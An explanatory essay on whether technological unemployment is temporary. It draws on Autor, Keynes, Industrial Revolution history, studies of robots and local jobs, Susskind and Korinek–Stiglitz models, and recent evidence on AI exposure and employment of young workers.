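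So Polanyi's paradox no longer gives much reason to think that office work is safe. People may still complement machines by taking responsibility for decisions or by serving customers who want to deal with a person. But these roles are narrower than the general advantage in problem-solving and creativity that Autor, in 2015, expected workers to keep.

### How Autor's view changed

Autor became less certain about the effects of technology, but later found a new reason for hope. In a 2022 review, *The labor market impacts of technological change*, he described how economists had lost some of their traditional optimism about these effects, and called the current period one of "Artificial Intelligence uncertainty".

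Two years later, *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (Autor 2024) used the weakening of Polanyi's paradox to argue for AI. Traditional computers could not exercise judgement, so they made people who could, such as doctors and lawyers, more valuable. If AI can learn from examples what experts cannot put into words, it might help a nurse or a technician do some of the work that now requires a doctor. The working-paper version, *How AI Could Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, called this "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible".

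An experiment he published with six Google employees in October 2026 gives this hope mixed support. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'* that it involved 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. The researchers gave an AI drafting tool to a randomly chosen two-thirds of them. After 90 days, access to the tool had raised the quality of drafts by 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move a lawyer from the 50th percentile to about the 65th. The researchers then took the tool away and tested the lawyers' own judgement. Only those with seven or more years of experience had improved on average.

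The tool worked for a firm that only wants better drafts. But if junior lawyers do not learn from using it, they may not become the experts whose judgement the firm will need later. The study covers one profession and one tool over three months, and Google made the tool, ran the study and paid for it.

Autor still does not expect jobs to run out. In a January 2026 interview, quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and jobs interview with David Autor* (2026), he said that America was running out of workers instead. He worried that people's expertise could lose its value. A translator's children may choose data science, but that does not help the translator. He told Lichtenberg much the same in October, saying that AI may destroy some specialties while creating others, and that the people who lose the old careers are generally not the ones who get the new roles.

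In June he had said that he did not expect a world in which human judgement, empathy and know-how have "no economic value", according to MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* Even if he is right, human judgement could still earn many people less than they need to live on.

### If labour became superfluous

Autor conceded in 2015 that no economic law guarantees that every adult can earn a living with just a sound mind and good character. Most people's income depends on their labour being scarce. If machines make that labour superfluous, he wrote, "our chief economic problem will be one of distribution, not of scarcity". The economist Daniel Susskind later took this possibility more seriously and called it structural technological unemployment.

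Autor did not think great wealth would be easy to share, because people had always fought over distribution. He cited models by Jeffrey Sachs, Laurence Kotlikoff and others in which a burst of robot productivity enriches the generation that owns the robots but reduces demand for their children's labour. In those models a suitable tax on capital can leave everyone better off, so the danger lies in bad government rather than in robots. But Autor thought the world was far from such abundance, and sided with the economist Herbert Simon, who had written in 1966 that the world's problems for the next generation would be problems of scarcity.

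## Whether the maladjustment is temporary

When Keynes called the maladjustment temporary, he could have meant that every displaced worker would find another job, that each wave of displacement would end, or that total unemployment would return to its old level, and any one of these can be true without the others.

Unemployment can be temporary for each displaced worker and still persist across the workforce, because machines keep displacing others. Suppose machines displace 5 of every 100 workers each year, and each of them needs two years to find new work. After two years, as many people return to work each year as lose their jobs, and 10 of every 100 are unemployed at any given time.

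From the third year on in this example, people find new uses for labour exactly as fast as they save it. On a strict reading of Keynes's definition, the phase of maladjustment is then over, even though 10 people are still out of work.

The number of people out of work because of displacement is the number displaced each year multiplied by the average number of years they wait for a new job. Halving the wait therefore reduces unemployment as much as halving the pace of displacement. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, get a similar result from standard models of job search, in which faster technical change separates more people from their jobs and unemployment settles at a higher level.

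Unemployment can also fall without the displaced workers finding new jobs. The economic historians Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, quote the American labour economist Ewan Clague, who thought in 1935 that more workers would continue to be displaced than reabsorbed. He added that in time "the surplus of older workers will be eliminated by age and death". The problem would then be temporary for the economy but not for those workers.

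### The Industrial Revolution

Mokyr and colleagues conclude that machines did not cause large-scale unemployment during the Industrial Revolution. Their evidence is mostly indirect, since Britain kept no national count of the unemployed at the time. They point out that factory workers complained about long hours, which would be odd if work had been running out. They also note that most economists had lost interest in the question by the late nineteenth century. The complaints are not conclusive, because some people can work long hours while others have no work.

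They explain the recovery much as Autor does. Early machines could do only a limited number of things, and factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products also created new industries, which economists of the time had largely failed to foresee.

But the new jobs did not necessarily go to the people who had lost the old ones. After 1815 factories quickly put handloom weavers and frame knitters out of business, and the real incomes of most people who worked at home fell while factory wages rose. Mokyr and colleagues call this transition "by and large a one-generation affair". The weavers' children could become engineers or telegraph operators. After 1840 more of the displaced could also emigrate to North America, which would reduce unemployment in Britain without creating jobs there.

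Pay recovered even more slowly than employment. British wages hardly rose before 1815, by one estimate, and in the mid-1850s were still less than 30 per cent above their 1780s level, a rise of under 0.4 per cent a year. By many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

Keynes may be right that the maladjustment is temporary for the British economy, but that is no help to a weaver whose working life ends before the maladjustment does. Keynes himself had mocked this kind of reassurance in 1923, when he wrote that "in the long run we are all dead".

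### Robots and local jobs

Industrial robots provide a more recent test, with much better data. The number of robots in the United States and western Europe quadrupled between 1993 and 2007. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared changes in employment and wages across 722 American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work.

In "Robots and Jobs", Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo counted an area as more exposed to robots if many of its people had worked in industries that later adopted them, such as car-making. They used European data to measure how fast each industry was adopting robots, because American firms might have bought them for reasons that also affected jobs, such as worsening relations with their workers. The European data help to filter out those reasons.

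Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of an area's population in work by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with an area without robots. Robot use in America rose by roughly that amount from 1993 to 2007. Some of the losses were in shops and building firms, whose customers had less to spend. The result held when they left out Detroit, the most exposed area, and when they allowed for Chinese imports. Before 1990, employment and wages had followed similar trends in more and less exposed areas.

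Robots in one place can create jobs in another, so comparing areas does not measure the national job loss. Suppose robots eliminate 60 jobs in one town, while cheaper cars leave people in a second town with more money to spend, which creates 20 jobs there. The gap between the towns is 80 jobs, but their combined loss is 40. If the second town had gained 60 jobs, the gap would be 120 and the combined loss zero.

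To estimate the national effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model in which areas trade with each other and people across the country share the profits from robots. In this model, each additional robot per thousand workers lowers national employment by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. That is a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs in all. These figures are less certain than the local ones because they depend on the model's assumptions, such as that robots cut costs by about 30 per cent and that each does the work of three people.

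The main estimates stop in 2007, which is too early to show whether the jobs came back. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the local loss of employment per robot was about 40 per cent smaller and the loss of wages about 40 per cent larger. They suggest that some of the lost employment may have returned as wages kept adjusting. If so, the maladjustment was partly temporary, but people got back to work by accepting lower pay. Firms had installed more robots by 2014, so the estimated national loss hardly changed, at about 420,000 jobs.

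In *Robots at work* (2018), Graetz and Michaels found less harm. They compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and estimated that robots added about 0.37 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour. Robots did not significantly reduce total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it fell. Summarizing their earlier results on Robohub, a robotics website, they reported that robots cut the hours of low-skilled workers and, to a lesser extent, middle-skilled workers.

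The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A comparison of industries can miss jobs lost at local shops that close after a nearby car plant lays people off, and a national loss as small as 0.2 percentage points might not be statistically significant in data from 17 countries. Neither study followed individual workers, so neither shows how long displaced workers took to find another job.

### How the phase could become permanent

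In *Technological Unemployment*, Daniel Susskind (2021) distinguishes frictional from structural technological unemployment, which helps to separate a long phase of maladjustment from a permanent one. In the frictional kind, there is enough work, but displaced people cannot or will not take it. They may lack the skills, live in the wrong place, or feel that the work does not fit who they are. Some American men who lost factory jobs, for instance, may prefer no job to one in nursing or childcare, which mostly women do. In the structural kind, there is too little work even for people who would retrain, move and take any job.

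Frictional technological unemployment can last for the rest of a person's life, but it still fits Keynes's idea of a temporary phase, because the next generation can train for different jobs. Structural technological unemployment would not be temporary, because the next generation would also have too little work.

Susskind thinks structural technological unemployment could arise because complementarity and growing demand create jobs for people only while they can do the work more cheaply than machines. A candle-maker may work faster than before, but that hardly matters for employment if a machine makes candles for less.

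Machines may also take tasks that do not exist yet. In one model that Susskind discusses, displaced workers become cheaper to employ, so firms have a reason to invent new tasks for them. Susskind argues that firms did not do the same for displaced horses because there was nothing left for horses to do on a similar scale, however cheap they became. He thinks people could move closer to that position as machines improve.

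This is a good argument that structural technological unemployment is possible, but not that it is coming. People can end up with fewer kinds of task and still have plenty of work. If machines did everything except care for the old, and people wanted enough care, everyone could have a job. Susskind also notes that AT&T, the most valuable American company in 1964, had 758,611 employees, while Apple had only 132,000 in 2018. This is weak evidence, because far more Americans had jobs in 2018 than in 1964.

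Mokyr and colleagues find it "frighteningly plausible" that machines will disrupt large parts of the labour market this time, but they think lasting mass unemployment is highly unlikely. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in what they do least badly, even if machines do everything better. That would leave most people with something useful to do, but it does not guarantee a living wage. If a machine costs $3 an hour to run and does every task in a third of the time a person needs, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than $1 an hour.

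Korinek and Stiglitz study an economy in which machines can replace people completely. They write output as Y = F(K, H + M), where K is capital such as buildings and ordinary equipment, H is human labour and M is machine labour. The model adds H and M together, so an hour of machine labour is as good as an hour of human labour.

With a common form of F, Y = K^(1/3) × (H + M)^(2/3), the wage is proportional to the cube root of K/(H + M). If machines add as much labour as people already supply and capital stays the same, the wage falls by about 21 per cent. If capital then doubles, the wage returns to its old level. The fall is therefore temporary if people can build more of whatever else production needs, but permanent if production depends on something they cannot make more of, such as land. Korinek and Stiglitz cite research suggesting that capital may take decades to catch up, so even a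 temporary fall could last a long time.

Downward pressure on wages leads to unemployment when employers do not cut pay far enough to hire everyone. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that employers may keep wages up because people who think their pay is unfair put in less effort. In the worst case, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee also feared, a person's work is worth less than it costs to keep that person fit for work. Without government support, this kind of unemployment would last.

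A "temporary" phase of maladjustment may also continue until somebody acts to end it. In Korinek and Stiglitz's account of the Great Depression, new farming methods reduced farm incomes, and rural workers could not afford to move to the cities or train for jobs there until government intervention during the Second World War helped them do both. The example is disputed, because Keynes attributed the slump to a collapse of investment.

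### Whether more spending can replace lost jobs

The Economic Policy Institute, a pro-union think tank in Washington, thinks machines are unlikely to cause mass unemployment. It attributes rising unemployment to weak demand. Better machines raise what the workforce could produce, so spending has to rise too, and governments and central banks can make sure it does.

The American record since the Second World War supports part of this. From 1948 to 1953 output per hour grew by 4.1 per cent a year and unemployment averaged 4.2 per cent. From 1973 to 1980 output per hour grew by only 1.2 per cent a year, but unemployment averaged 6.7 per cent. Rapid growth in output per hour therefore does not have to cause high unemployment. It may not have caused the low unemployment of 1948 to 1953 either, since strong demand can raise both employment and output per hour.

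The Economic Policy Institute also cites a 2018 study by Autor and Anna Salomons, which found that when productivity in an industry rose by 1 per cent, employment in that industry fell by 0.1 per cent on average. But the extra income created almost enough jobs elsewhere to offset the loss, and cheaper supplies helped other industries add nearly twice as many jobs as the first industry lost.

People also change jobs far more often than worries about machines might suggest. In the year before the pandemic, 3.7 per cent of American workers left their jobs every month, according to the Economic Policy Institute, and unemployment was also about 3.7 per cent. Dividing unemployment by the monthly rate of leaving implies that the average job-leaver was out of work for no more than about a month. That average includes people who went straight to a new job, and displaced workers usually take longer,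 but many people can leave their jobs without many being unemployed at once.

More spending works well against weak demand. It also helps with frictional technological unemployment, because employers who are short of staff have more reason to train people. It does little about Susskind's structural kind, because if machines can do the new work more cheaply, the extra money will mostly pay for machines. The Economic Policy Institute relies on the record of earlier technologies, which left people plenty to do. It accepts that AI could turn out differently, and that some displaced workers, particularly older ones, may never find a job as good as the one they lost.

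### AI and young workers

Some of the best evidence on AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from the American payroll company ADP to compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the highly exposed occupations fell by 16 per cent relative to the less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than helping people do it.

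A revised version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), covers millions of workers up to June 2026. It contains no evidence of widespread displacement across the economy, which is notable because Brynjolfsson co-wrote *Race Against the Machine*. But the gap for young workers had widened. Their employment in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers.

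The 19 per cent is the gap in employment between the more and less exposed occupations, not the share of workers who lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, for example, a 19 per cent gap would put employment in the exposed ones at about 89, a fall of 11 per cent. Firms can also create this gap by hiring fewer graduates, without dismissing anybody.

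AI may not be the only cause of the decline. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, and they still found the decline when they left out technology companies. Their results make interest rates a less likely explanation but don't rule them out, because a firm that needs to save money may stop hiring juniors in some occupations before others.

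The timing also makes AI's role harder to establish. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. US interest rates started to rise in March of that year, but ChatGPT didn't come out until the end of November. Brookings, another Washington think tank, describes studies of this kind as looking at how employment correlates with exposure to AI. Anything else that affected the same occupations at the same time could produce the same pattern.

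If AI is the cause, this wave of displacement had not ended by June 2026, since the gap was still widening, but there was no sign of it in total employment. The payroll figures are less useful for judging whether each young person eventually finds work, because they compare age groups, and nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 when ChatGPT came out had left that group by June 2026. A graduate who didn't get a programming job in 2023 may since have become a teacher or may still be looking, and the gap would be the same either way. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people through their careers, and the oldest of them are only about 30.
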